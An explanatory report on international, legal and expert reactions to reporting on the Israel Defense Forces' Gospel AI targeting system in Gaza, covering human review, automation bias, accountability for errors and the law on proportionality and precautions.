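# International and Expert Reactions to the 2023 Report on Israel's Gospel AI Targeting System

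## What the report said and how officials responded

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) is an artificial-intelligence system that helps the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) find targets to attack in Gaza. It is a decision-support system, which analyses data and recommends an action that a person then approves or rejects. It reportedly recommends mainly buildings and other structures. The IDF first used it in an operation in 2021 and described it publicly in early November 2023. It drew wider attention after *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, appeared on 30 November 2023.

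Israel had by then been bombing Gaza for almost two months, following the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, in which about 1,200 people died by Israel's count. Around 15,000 Palestinians had reportedly died since. Abraham attributed part of that toll to how quickly the IDF could now find targets. Over the following months and years, governments, UN officials, the Red Cross, human rights groups and legal scholars argued over whether human reviewers still made the decisions and whether the strikes could comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how wars are fought. They also argued over whether rules for autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, apply to software that only recommends targets.

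Much of the official reaction came only after the same outlets published a second investigation in April 2024. That investigation covered Lavender, a separate Israeli system that marks individuals as suspected militants.

### The investigation and its sources

Seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community spoke anonymously to the two outlets. They included military intelligence and air force personnel who had taken part in operations in Gaza. Abraham also drew on testimony from Palestinians, data and documents from Gaza, and statements by the IDF Spokesperson and other Israeli bodies.

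From this material, +972 Magazine concluded that three factors "appear to have contributed" to the scale of the destruction. The IDF had widened its permission to bomb targets that are not distinctly military, loosened its limits on expected civilian deaths, and was using AI to generate more potential targets than ever before. The first two were decisions by commanders that did not require software. The magazine did not try to estimate how much each factor contributed.

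The wider permission applied mainly to "power targets", the IDF's term for residential towers in city centres and public buildings such as universities, banks and government offices. According to the IDF Spokesperson, these made up 1,329 of the 2,687 targets that Israel bombed in the first five days of the war. Three sources who had planned or carried out such strikes in earlier operations said the aim was to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. Abraham's other categories were tactical targets such as armed cells and rocket launchers, underground targets (mostly tunnels), and the family homes of suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

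The sources connected the Gospel mainly with the targeting of family homes. They said that most senior Hamas officials go into tunnels when a war starts, but that a system that sifts more data than "tens of thousands of intelligence officers" could handle lets the IDF find the homes of fairly junior members. One security official recalled that the IDF did not regularly mark such homes for bombing in earlier operations. If that is right, the system and commanders' willingness to approve such strikes reinforced each other. Finding junior members' homes quickly matters only if commanders will approve strikes on them, and that approval would lead to far fewer strikes if analysts had to find every home by hand.

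The report's evidence is uneven. The IDF itself had announced that the Gospel existed and that it sped up the production of targets. One source had worked in the Targets Administrative Division, which the IDF created in 2019 to produce targets with the help of AI, and said it was "like a factory" where staff felt judged by the number of targets they generated. But the headline phrase came from a former officer, and several of the most detailed accounts concern earlier wars. The security official who described the new policy on junior members' homes prefaced the description with "To my understanding". For how the IDF used the Gospel after 7 October, the report relies on insiders' testimony, not internal documents.

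### Targets produced and targets struck

Two sets of numbers carried most of the argument about speed, and they count different things.

Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, told the Israeli news site Ynet in a 2023 interview, quoted by +972 Magazine, that there had been times when the military created 50 targets a year in Gaza. In the 2021 operation, he said, "the machine produced 100 targets in one day". The comparison is loose because it sets a slow period against the pace of an 11-day war. It also doesn't measure the Gospel alone, since Kochavi was describing the work of the Targets Administrative Division, which had hundreds of officers and soldiers, and did not name the Gospel in the quoted passage.

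The IDF Spokesperson said Israel had struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, up to 10 November 2023. IDF's *Daily Recap* (2023) for 8 November gives a consistent figure of over 14,000. +972 Magazine compared the total with those of Israel's four previous major operations in Gaza. Dividing each total by the number of days it covers gives the daily averages.

| Operation | Length | Targets struck | Average per day |
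|---|---|---|---|
| Cast Lead, 2008 | 22 days | 3,400 | about 155 |
| Pillar of Defense, 2012 | 8 days | about 1,500 | about 188 |
| Protective Edge, 2014 | 51 days | 5,266 to 6,231 | about 103 to 122 |
| Guardian of the Walls, 2021 | 11 days | 1,500 | about 136 |
| War from October 2023, first 35 days | 35 days | 15,000 | about 430 |

So the IDF was striking about three times as many targets a day as in 2021, but these figures do not show that the Gospel caused the increase. The IDF was already using the Gospel in 2021, and its daily rate that year was lower than in 2008 or 2012, before the system's first operational use. Some of the targets struck may also have come from an older list, another tool or an analyst's own work. Neither the investigation nor the IDF's account of the system gives the number of struck targets that began as Gospel recommendations.

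Sources who had served in the earlier operations said that, at 100 to 200 strikes a day, the air force had run out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. In 2023 it had not run out after nearly two months of striking at a much higher rate. AI may be part of the explanation. The official in charge of the IDF's target bank had said earlier in 2023 that AI allowed the military, for the first time, to generate targets faster than it attacked them. A broader definition of a target may be another part. Israel put the number of Hamas members in Gaza at about 30,000, and if any member's home qualifies, there would be a very large number of targets even without AI.

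### The Gospel's place in the targeting process

The IDF (2024) gives the most detailed official description in a document of 18 June 2024, last updated in October 2026. The Gospel combines data from separate datasets and suggests physical objects with a greater potential of being linked to an armed group for an intelligence analyst to examine more closely. The analyst reviews the basis for the suggestion, adds other information where relevant, and decides whether the object meets the legal definition of a military objective. An authorised intelligence officer must approve that finding.

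Even then, an operational commander decides whether to order a strike, after hearing from officers of other professions. Before the attack, IDF procedures require feasible precautions to spare civilians and an assessment of proportionality. The IHL rule of proportionality prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The IDF says officers must make this assessment for each strike and may not approve strikes by category.

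According to this description of the rules, the Gospel is used early in a long process, and people make every decision after that. The sources who spoke to +972 Magazine said that in practice a person looked at each target but did not need to spend much time on it.

The IDF does not specify which kinds of intelligence feed the Gospel, or what leads the system to pick out one building over another. It lists the sources that can be used to identify targets in general: satellite and aerial images, intercepted communications, human sources, sensors, enemy documents, and public material. The Jerusalem Post, relaying a Washington Post investigation, mentions intercepted communications and satellite footage.

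No error rate for the Gospel is public, but two reports give reasons to expect errors. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the IDF was using in Gaza, including the Gospel and Lavender, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, treats occasional mistakes as inevitable in any such system, and its analyst saw no sign of a process for correcting the model while it was in use. David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, told The National (2024) that people should not jump to conclusions, because Israel's military had given no independent access to its system. He thought that if things were going wrong, the fault lay with the rules people had set and not with malfunctioning machines. Without access, however, outsiders cannot confirm or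 rule out a malfunction.

### How Lavender differs

The 90% accuracy figure sometimes cited for the Gospel refers to Lavender, a different system. Intelligence officers interviewed for the April 2024 investigation said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100, based on how many characteristics of a militant each person matched. Fortune (2024), which summarised the claims but could not verify them, reported that the resulting list held as many as 37,000 people at one point. The officers said they knew that Lavender was right about militants only 90% of the time.

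IEMed (2025), a research institute in Barcelona, makes the usual distinction that the Gospel identifies fixed targets such as buildings, while Lavender profiles people. The IDF similarly distinguishes a tool that identifies physical objects from a database about members of armed groups. In practice the two categories overlap, because the reason for bombing a family home is a person who lives there. Abraham's sources said in November 2023 that the Gospel recommended such homes as targets. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an analysis on the international law blog Opinio Juris, summarises the allegation against the Gospel as tracking junior operatives to their houses. Critics of strikes on family homes could therefore be referring to either system or both.

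### The IDF's own account

The IDF was at first willing to publicize the Gospel. In a statement on 2 November 2023, four weeks before the investigation was published, its spokesperson said the system "enables the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". A senior intelligence official added that it allowed precise strikes that caused great damage to the enemy and "minimal damage to non-combatants".

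When +972 Magazine asked for comment, the IDF spokesperson discussed the conduct of the war in general, saying that the IDF followed international law and attacked military targets, not civilians, while Hamas placed its fighters and equipment among civilians and used them as human shields. The spokesperson also cited the IDF's warnings before attacks, including more than 25,000 live phone calls. The spokesperson did not address the magazine's questions about specific strikes and, in the quoted replies, did not discuss the Gospel.

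The denials became more specific after the Lavender investigation. In a statement to The Guardian, which Fortune quoted, the IDF said that it had no AI system for identifying militants or predicting who might be one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. The statement did not address the Gospel's use in targeting buildings.

The June 2024 document covers both systems. In it, the IDF says it is "completely false" that the systems autonomously select targets or that the military uses them to strike in ways inconsistent with international law. It says the tools cannot "select or generate targets on their own". In 2023, however, the spokesperson had spoken of automatic tools that produce targets, and Kochavi of a machine that produced 100 in a day, so the description of a machine producing targets came from the IDF as well as from its critics. The 2023 and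 2024 statements are compatible if a "target" in 2023 meant a candidate that analysts still had to check.

Abraham's sources claimed in November 2023 that people reviewed the Gospel's targets only briefly, not that nobody reviewed them. Denying that the system is autonomous therefore also fails to address part of the complaint.

The IDF later went further and argued that AI had made the war less deadly for civilians. In a statement to The Washington Post, reprinted by The Jerusalem Post, it said claims that its use of AI endangered lives were "off the mark" and that the tools had, if anything, "minimized collateral damage". The quoted statement includes no figures to check the claim about collateral damage. An intelligence official told The Washington Post, according to the NZ Herald, that an officer must sign off on any recommendation.

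### Reactions from governments and the United Nations

Few governments responded to the Gospel by name. In an early exchange in the United Kingdom, a member of parliament asked on 11 December 2023 whether ministers had discussed with Israel the reports that it was using AI to identify targets in Gaza. The question can only have concerned the Gospel or Israeli AI in general, because the Lavender investigation did not appear until months later. Parallel Parliament's *Gaza* (2023) reproduces the 19 December reply from David Rutley, a Foreign Office minister, who said that the prime minister and foreign secretary had stressed to Israeli leaders the importance of IHL and of minimising civilian casualties, and that British governments do not comment on military intelligence matters.

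The subject came up again in the House of Commons on 27 February 2024. Sarah Champion, who chaired a parliamentary select committee, had just visited the Gaza border, where a senior UN security official had said that drones were gathering data that AI algorithms then turned into targets. Champion asked the government to urge Israel to ensure that the algorithms protected people covered by IHL. Parallel Parliament's *Israel and Gaza Debate* (2024) records the minister's reply that lawyers are present when Israel selects targets, as in the British military, and that this should give Champion "some comfort". The minister engaged with the question, but addressed only the legal advice that surrounds a strike, not the quality of the data or recommendations that reach the lawyers.

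The Lavender investigation, published on 3 April 2024, drew a much faster response. Israel was already under pressure that week over its killing of seven aid workers. The next day, White House national security spokesperson John Kirby told CNN that the United States was looking into the Lavender report and had not verified it (Singh, *US looking at report that Israel used AI to identify bombing targets*, Reuters). The US government does not appear to have published any findings.

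On 5 April the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he was "deeply troubled" by reports that the Israeli bombing campaign used AI to help identify targets, particularly in densely populated residential areas. He said life-and-death decisions should not be left to "the cold calculation of algorithms". AFP's *UN chief ‘deeply troubled’ by reports Israel using AI* presents the remarks as a response to the Lavender investigation. Guterres named neither Lavender nor the Gospel, and his comment about residential areas would apply equally to the Gospel.

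The clearest official reference to the Gospel came on 15 April 2024 from five UN special rapporteurs, who are unpaid independent experts appointed by the Human Rights Council, not UN staff. They were Balakrishnan Rajagopal (housing), Francesca Albanese (the occupied Palestinian territory), Reem Alsalem (violence against women and girls), Michael Fakhri (food) and Paula Gaviria Betancur (internally displaced persons). In a statement published by the UN, they named "Gospel", "Lavender" and "Where's Daddy?", a tool that reportedly tracked suspects to their homes. They also condemned the bombing of power targets, a subject of the November 2023 investigation, so they were responding to that investigation as well as to the later reporting on Lavender.

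The experts said that, "if proven true", the use of these systems together with lowered human diligence would help explain the number of deaths and destroyed homes. They noted that more than 15,000 people, almost half of the civilian dead up to then, had died in the first six weeks, when the IDF "seem[ed]" to have relied largely on AI to select targets. The timing alone does not show that AI caused those deaths, because the looser rules that Abraham's sources described were also in force during those weeks. The experts attached no condition to their judgment of the destruction itself, which they called a crime against humanity.

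British ministers gave general answers. On 17 April the member of parliament Anum Qaisar cited Lavender and its reported error rates and asked what discussions the government had held about AI in combat. In the exchange, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Humanitarian Situation in Gaza* (2024), Rutley replied that too many civilians had died and that Israel should take greater care, but did not mention AI. On 30 April Andrew Mitchell, the deputy foreign secretary, answered a written question about the alleged use of AI software in Gaza. His one-sentence reply, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Gaza* (2024), was that ministers and officials regularly raised "a range of issues" with Israel.

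Israel's alleged use of AI came up at the International Court of Justice in May 2024, in South Africa's case against Israel under the Genocide Convention. The court's *Verbatim Record* (2024) for 16 May shows that South Africa's agent, Vusimuzi Madonsela, listed "artificial intelligence systems" among the means by which Israel killed civilians, along with airstrikes and executions. He named no system in that passage. Dawn's *Israel claims South Africa wrong about Gaza extermination zones, AI-assisted strikes* (2024) reports that Israel's counsel, Tamar Kaplan Tourgeman, replied the next day that the accusation that Israel used AI to decide on military targets came from an unreliable media report. The dispute was thus partly about the reliability of journalism based on anonymous sources, and dependence on such sources is also the main weakness of the evidence outside court.

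A UN Special Committee, which the General Assembly created in 1968 to investigate Israeli practices in the occupied territories, raised serious concerns about Israel's "AI-enhanced targeting systems" in a report covering October 2023 to July 2024. Its members at the time were Malaysia, Senegal and Sri Lanka. The UN (2024) press release of 14 November quotes the committee as stating as fact that Israel used "AI-assisted targeting, with minimal human oversight", and that this, combined with heavy bombs, showed disregard for Israel's duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. The press release does not name the Gospel or Lavender. It cites the large number of women and children among the casualties as evidence of the systems' impact, although those deaths could equally have resulted from the choice of bombs and the limits that commanders set.

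## Whether human reviewers were in control

The IDF responded to its critics by saying that a person approves every target. Most critics did not deny this, but argued that the approval meant little because reviewers lacked the time, information or independence to overrule the software. Settling the dispute requires evidence of what analysts actually did with each recommendation, which written procedures cannot provide.

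### Automation bias and meaningful human control

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. *Beyond the Headlines* (2024), a Lieber Institute article by the former IDF legal adviser Tal Mimran and three other researchers, calls it hard to avoid in heavy fighting. An analyst shows this bias by approving a building as a target that he or she would have rejected on the same evidence if no machine had recommended it. A fast approval does not prove bias, since the evidence may be plain or a superior may want more targets quickly.

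Meaningful human control is a standard for the whole process. It has no agreed definition, but the core idea is that people must understand decisions to use force and be able to change them. Article 36, a British non-profit that works on weapons policy, coined the term. Its *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy, called for such control "over individual attacks" and listed minimum requirements. People who plan an attack need information about the target area, the mission and the weapon's effects, and need to know why a specific object was suggested as a target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

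In a later paper for UN talks, by its managing partner Richard Moyes, Article 36 (2016) added that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent to its users, and that people should be able to intervene in time. Moyes wrote that someone who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Article 36 meant the phrase "meaningful human control" to start a negotiation over details, and its meaning has drifted since. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that people often drop the words "over individual attacks", which leaves unclear what humans are supposed to control.

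Both ideas require more than a person "in the loop", which means only that the process cannot continue until someone acts. A clerk who must sign every form is in the loop even without reading any of them. Automation bias is one way to lose meaningful control, but a sceptical analyst who cannot see the evidence also lacks meaningful control.

Critics argue that human approval of the Gospel's recommendations becomes a formality. They say that the system produces a great many recommendations, and that reviewers have little time and cannot see how the system reached each one. They also say that superiors judge reviewers by their output.

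### The volume of recommendations

The IDF's own counts show that it struck targets very quickly, but the Gospel's share is much less certain. Brumfiel's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, puts the share at about 200 of the 1,500 targets struck in 2021. For the later war, The Washington Post cites a November 2023 IDF announcement that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. "Helped" could mean anything from finding a building to adding a detail to an old file.

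Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, told Brumfiel that at this pace reviews become "more and more constrained" in the judgment people can exercise. That depends on how many people do the reviewing. According to The Washington Post, about 300 soldiers staffed the IDF's target operation around the clock early in the war. If each worked an eight-hour shift, they put in 2,400 hours a day, or five to six hours for each of the roughly 430 targets the IDF struck daily. The time left for review was probably far shorter, since some of those soldiers did other work and the analysts also had to vet Lavender's output and suggestions that did not lead to strikes. Still, the staffing figure does not rule out careful review.

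Noah Sylvia, an analyst at RUSI, first thought careful review was likely, and in an early RUSI commentary expected commanders to demand cross-checks by several human sources, which would offset some of the time the AI saved. By mid-2024 Sylvia had moved towards the critics, arguing in a second RUSI commentary that the number of strikes supported the claim that people were not thoroughly analysing each target. Sylvia attributed the hurried review to automation bias, pressure to produce targets and ordinary fatigue. Of these, only automation bias is specific to machines, since analysts under a quota would also hurry through files compiled by hand.

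### How long reviewers spent

The evidence on how much time reviewers had comes from a few anonymous sources. One, from the IDF's Targets Administrative Division, told +972 Magazine that staff prepared targets automatically, worked from a checklist and had "no time to delve deep into the target". None of the magazine's sources who described brief reviews of the Gospel's targets said how long the reviews took.

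The usually quoted figure of 20 seconds per target comes from testimony about Lavender. In a statement reproduced by Common Dreams, an officer identified as B. described spending 20 seconds on each target, handling dozens a day and feeling like "a stamp of approval". B.'s remaining check was to confirm, if necessary by listening to a voice, that the person Lavender had marked was a man, and this check has no equivalent for a building. According to the Lavender investigation, excerpted in Longreads (2024), the practice was limited to the early stages of the war, when the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence. B.'s testimony is good evidence that at least one part of the IDF tolerated nominal review, but it does not show how long anyone spent on a recommendation from the Gospel.

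The Washington Post reported that analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet each recommendation from the Gospel and Lavender. An analyst could clear 160 recommendations in an eight-hour shift at the fastest rate, but only one or two at the slowest. Readers don't know how often reviews fell near either end of that range, or which system's targets took longer, so they can find support in it for either the IDF or its critics.

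The Conversation cites a 2023 Middle East Eye story in which an Israeli intelligence office called human review of every AI-generated target in Gaza "not feasible at all". This contradicts both the IDF's account of its rules and the +972 sources, who described brief reviews. Because the quotation is second-hand, it is weak evidence for such a strong claim.

### What reviewers could see

Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety specialist, told Brumfiel that AI systems work from statistical correlations in past data and not from "any type of reasoning". In her view, their scale and complexity make it impossible to trace a decision to a specific design choice.

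*Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield* (2024), by Mimran and Gal Dahan, a researcher at an Israeli policy centre, reports the IDF's reply that the Gospel gives the analyst accessible and understandable information behind each recommendation, so that the analyst can examine the intelligence independently. The Washington Post partly supports this, reporting that an analyst could double-click to see the information that had led to a prediction.

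Khlaaf and the IDF may both be right, because they are describing different things. An analyst who can open the satellite image and the intercepted call can judge whether they show a weapons store, but cannot tell how the software weighed them, what it left out, or whether it makes the same mistake about every building of a certain kind.

Commanders apparently knew less than analysts about where intelligence came from. According to The Washington Post, intelligence reports to senior leaders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human sources. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official said, adding that even the person preparing the report might not have known the difference. Commanders cannot apply extra caution to AI-derived intelligence if they don't know which intelligence is AI-derived. The critics' premise is therefore stronger for the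 people who approved strikes than for the analysts who first checked the suggestions.

### Whether approval became a formality

In *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (Lieber Institute, 2024), Klaudia Klonowska, a doctoral researcher in international law at the University of Amsterdam, reviewed what experts had written about the two systems. Several feared that human review had become nominal. Marta Bo, a legal scholar, warned that people come to over-rely on such systems, which then have "too much influence over complex human decisions". Moyes feared that people with less time to deliberate would become "cogs in a mechanized process". Mimran shared part of this worry, telling Brumfiel that officers under pressure may think "life will be much easier if we flow with the machine", which becomes dangerous if the machine is systematically wrong.

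Yet Mimran also supplied the main defence, in which he and Dahan argue that critics have mistaken an early step for the whole process. After an intelligence officer accepts a suggestion, it goes to a target room where legal advisers, operational advisers, engineers and more senior intelligence officers revise and sometimes reject it. For the Gospel in particular, they cite the IDF's statement that each selection undergoes a further examination and separate operational, legal and intelligence approval. They say that these later stages check both the facts about a target and the lawfulness of attacking it.

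Suppose, using invented figures, that a system makes 100 recommendations a day and 10 of them are wrong. Over 35 days, careful reviewers who catch eight of the ten errors each day would let 70 through, while hurried reviewers who catch only two would let 280 through. In both cases, a person would have approved every target that went forward. At 50 targets a year, the same error rate would produce five wrong recommendations a year before any review. Faster production therefore means that weak review lets many more errors through, even if the machine is no less accurate than the analysts it replaced.

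Three approvals are a much better safeguard than one only if the later reviewers examine the evidence afresh. If the target room's staff return to the underlying intelligence and catch half of the remaining errors, the hurried reviewers' eight daily errors fall to four. If they accept the identification as settled and ask only whether a strike on such a target would be lawful, all eight remain.

Mimran and Dahan rely on the IDF's formal position for their claim that targets receive separate approval. Five people told The Washington Post that a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate a target before it entered the target bank, so the procedure is fairly well attested. It is less clear how thoroughly people followed it at the height of the bombing. In the later RUSI commentary, Sylvia thought it unlikely that a lawyer rigorously examined every strike, and suggested that legal advice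 might have shrunk to confirming that predicted deaths fell within an accepted limit. Sylvia inferred this from the number of strikes, not from observing lawyers at work. Mimran and Dahan recommend that separate approval "always" apply, but their recommendation is not evidence that the IDF always did this.

### Experiments on automation bias

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how recommendations affect human judgment in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a simulated military identification task, with advice from either a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If soldiers respond the same way, brief training on a new tool could lead to more over-reliance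 than no training.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues studied simulated decisions to kill in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants judged whether images showed enemies or civilians, then a robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they usually reversed their judgment, and their accuracy fell substantially.

Neither study observed Israeli analysts, who have training, colleagues and intelligence files to draw on but work under wartime pressure that no survey can reproduce. The results make the critics' worry plausible, but they don't show how often analysts approved targets in Gaza without sufficient grounds. Estimating that would require IDF records, starting with how often analysts rejected the Gospel's suggestions.

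### Missing rejections and a dispute inside the IDF

The military may not be able to produce such records for the system's early use. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a group that promotes military cooperation between the United States and Israel, examined the 2021 operation, one of the Gospel's first trials. Its after-action report, which Brumfiel describes, found that the AI had plenty of training data on what counted as a target but lacked data on what did not, because the IDF had not collected the candidates that its analysts discarded. This biased the system's training.

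The gap matters because a system needs examples of both groups to learn to tell them apart. Suppose disturbed soil on farmland can mark either a buried rocket launcher or a new irrigation pipe. Analysts may rule out the pipes, but if nobody saves their rejections, the software learns only to associate disturbed soil with launchers. It will then keep flagging pipes as launchers, and analysts will have to keep catching the errors. The finding carries some weight because it comes from a group sympathetic to the Israeli military. However, it describes the system in 2021, and Blaise Misztal, the group's vice president, said in December 2023 that he hoped the IDF had since fixed the problem.

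The Washington Post, which interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, described a fierce argument among senior IDF officers that began years before October 2023, over the quality of AI-derived intelligence and whether recommendations received enough scrutiny. One audit found a language-processing tool less accurate than a human officer. Some Arabic tools misinterpreted important slang, and one could not distinguish references to watermelons from the Hamas code word for a bomb. The Gospel drew on estimates from many separate algorithms, so a misread conversation could affect its recommendations even if the Gospel itself worked correctly.

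The dispute was also about the role of analysts. Yossi Sariel, who in 2021 took command of the signals intelligence unit that built the Gospel, had written that AI could "blast open" the "human bottleneck" in producing targets. Under Sariel and other intelligence leaders, the unit cut Arabic specialists and removed several leaders whom colleagues regarded as resistant to AI. By October 2023, 60% of its staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share of a decade earlier. Audits had found errors, so the critics' complaint about accuracy does not depend on their motives. Some critics may have had careers or old methods to defend, and the unit's failure to prevent the October attack gave everyone involved a reason to assign blame.

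Misztal, who supported the technology, told the newspaper that finding enemy capabilities faster would shorten a war and reduce casualties. He recalled that in a 2021 briefing the IDF had stressed that its checks were rigorous. Mimran took a middle position, saying that AI was a "game-changer" for pace but not, in his opinion, for quality.

The newspaper's most specific evidence of weakened checks again concerns Lavender. Two people said the IDF had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without corroboration. The newspaper reported no similar change in the rules for the Gospel.

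### Who answers for an error

Brumfiel asks who is at fault if a wrong recommendation leads to a strike: the analyst who accepted it, the programmers who built the system or the intelligence officers who gathered the training data. People remain legally responsible for strikes, but Khlaaf doubts that anyone could trace a failure through a complex model to an individual.

Mimran and Dahan place responsibility on the military commander, who makes the final decision and whom the law already recognises. They want designers to understand the system's limits but would not hold them criminally accountable. According to The Washington Post, however, commanders did not know which findings came from AI. In an earlier Lieber Institute article, Mimran and others doubt that AI created the lack of accountability, since accountability for battlefield mistakes was "virtually nonexistent" with or without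 advanced technology. But they accept that a system that cannot explain its output is likely to hamper investigations into alleged breaches of IHL.

Klonowska thinks the debate has overlooked the engineers. According to the Lieber Institute survey, they decide which model suits the task, which data to train it on, how to label those data and what level of performance is acceptable. Her example is Lavender. Someone had to choose whose data to label "Hamas operative", and someone had to decide whether 90% accuracy in testing was good enough for use in targeting. These seemingly technical choices affect whom the military attacks.

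Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, explains the trade-off in setting a threshold for facial recognition. If operators require a higher confidence score before accepting a match, they get fewer false matches but miss more true ones. Any tool that sorts by likelihood involves a similar choice. For a system that suggests buildings, a low threshold puts more civilian buildings in front of analysts, and a high one leaves more military sites undiscovered. Deciding how many errors of one kind to accept in order to avoid the other is a moral and legal judgment, even when an engineer makes it.

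Nobody outside the IDF knows who made those choices for the Gospel. Suchman notes that outsiders do not know how the military validates its data or what assumptions it builds into categories such as "military objects". A commander may be held responsible for a strike without knowing how the engineers, who never approve strikes, set the threshold.

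## Whether the strikes could meet the law on civilian harm

Human review does not by itself make a strike lawful, since even a careful analyst can approve one that will kill too many civilians. A strike approved in a hurry may still be lawful. Lawyers therefore looked beyond the review process to the rules of international humanitarian law on distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack.

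### The rules and how they bind Israel

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, states these rules most fully. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52, a building is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including disproportionate ones. Article 57 requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify targets, and choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. They must also call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

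Israel is not a party to the Protocol, but it is bound by customary international law, which consists of general practices that states accept as legally binding. The core of all these rules is customary. Israel's Supreme Court applied the customary rule of proportionality in a 2006 judgment on targeted killings, giving the example of a sniper firing from a porch. The court said that shooting the sniper is proportionate even if a neighbour is harmed, but bombing the building and harming scores of residents is not. Lawyers disagree about whether some details are customary, such as the Protocol's presumption that a house is civilian in cases of doubt. But the dispute over Gaza is mainly about whether Israel followed the rules, not whether they apply.

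Lawyers judge the proportionality of each attack separately, based on what the commander expected from the information reasonably available beforehand. An attack on a weapons store may be lawful even if it kills a family sheltering there, provided the commander had good reason to think no civilians were inside. If a commander expects 20 civilian deaths for a trivial military gain, the attack is unlawful even if the bomb fails to explode.

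Neither a death toll alone nor a favourable comparison with other wars can settle whether strikes were proportionate. *Patterns of harm analysis*, by Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian casualties, records Israel's claim that civilian harm in Gaza is broadly consistent with, or even lower than, that in comparable campaigns. Even if that claim were true, it would not excuse any single excessive strike.

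Casualties still matter as evidence, because commanders cannot reasonably keep trusting the same predictions if strikes on homes repeatedly kill more people than predicted. In the later RUSI commentary, Sylvia saw no indication that the IDF was trying to learn from its strikes, and noted +972 Magazine's report that the military had stopped assessing the damage after attacks on junior militants.

### The "Collateral Damage 5" directive

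Five sources told +972 Magazine in November 2023 that the target file for a private home gives the number of civilians likely to die. The army then sets a general limit on that number. One source said that under a directive called "Collateral Damage 5", "we can act on all target files that are five or less". The source did not say when the directive was in force or how many of the files began as Gospel recommendations.

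The ceiling counts only civilian deaths, but proportionality also depends on what the attack would achieve. Suppose two files each list five expected civilian deaths, which the ceiling allows. One target is a senior commander who is directing current attacks, and the other is a junior member with no important role, at home with his family. The law may still prohibit the second strike, because five deaths that are not excessive for the advantage of stopping the commander may be excessive for the much smaller advantage of killing the junior member.

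The former security official who described the new policy on junior members' homes said that in his time, the IDF approved a strike on a house marked Collateral Damage 5 only if a senior Hamas commander was known to live there. If he understood the later policy correctly, the IDF came to accept the same number of deaths for a much smaller military gain.

A numerical limit on civilian deaths is not necessarily unlawful. The US military used a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value" in Iraq and Afghanistan, which Sylvia cites as a controversial precedent. Such a limit can require a more senior officer to approve strikes above it, while other officers still weigh each strike below it. The source's words could describe that arrangement, but they could also describe one in which five or fewer deaths was the only test, which would replace the legal judgment with a number.

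A limit on expected civilian deaths works only if the estimates are accurate. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data that the IDF had posted online, apparently by mistake, and that seemed to come from systems for monitoring evacuation and projecting civilian harm. The population figures for Gaza's 620 blocks were consistent with a ten-year-old census. The data also included more recent information on civilian movements, and Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the IDF used it. Sylvia, by contrast, saw no reason to doubt the IDF's casualty estimates, given the quality of its intelligence. But about 1.7 million people had left their homes by the time of the November investigation, so an estimate of five deaths that was correct in September could have been badly wrong in October.

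### The limits reported with Lavender

The best-known casualty limits come from the April 2024 investigation of Lavender, not from the reporting on the Gospel. According to Fortune's summary of that investigation, the IDF decided that as many as 15 or 20 civilian deaths were acceptable for each junior Hamas operative. Sources put the limit for a senior commander at more than 100.

Ben Saul, the UN special rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights, concluded that if the details were true, many Israeli strikes in Gaza would amount to the war crime of launching disproportionate attacks. The crime is harder to prove than a breach of the underlying rule, because the statute of the International Criminal Court requires an attacker to have known that the harm would be "clearly" excessive. An order to accept up to 20 civilian deaths for any low-ranking militant, without weighing each case,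 would be strong evidence of that knowledge.

The IDF replied that it does not carry out strikes when the expected collateral damage is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and that its procedures require each target to be assessed individually. But an officer quoted in the investigation said that during the war, "in practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist." If the officer is right, the IDF had lawful procedures but did not follow them.

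### Why lawyers worried more about precautions

Outsiders can rarely judge proportionality, because they do not know how much civilian harm and military advantage the commander expected. There is also no formula for weighing deaths against military advantage. Precautions are easier to examine, since they concern what people did before the attack and how much time they had to do it. In her Lieber Institute survey, Klonowska found that feasible precautions were the main concern among legal experts.

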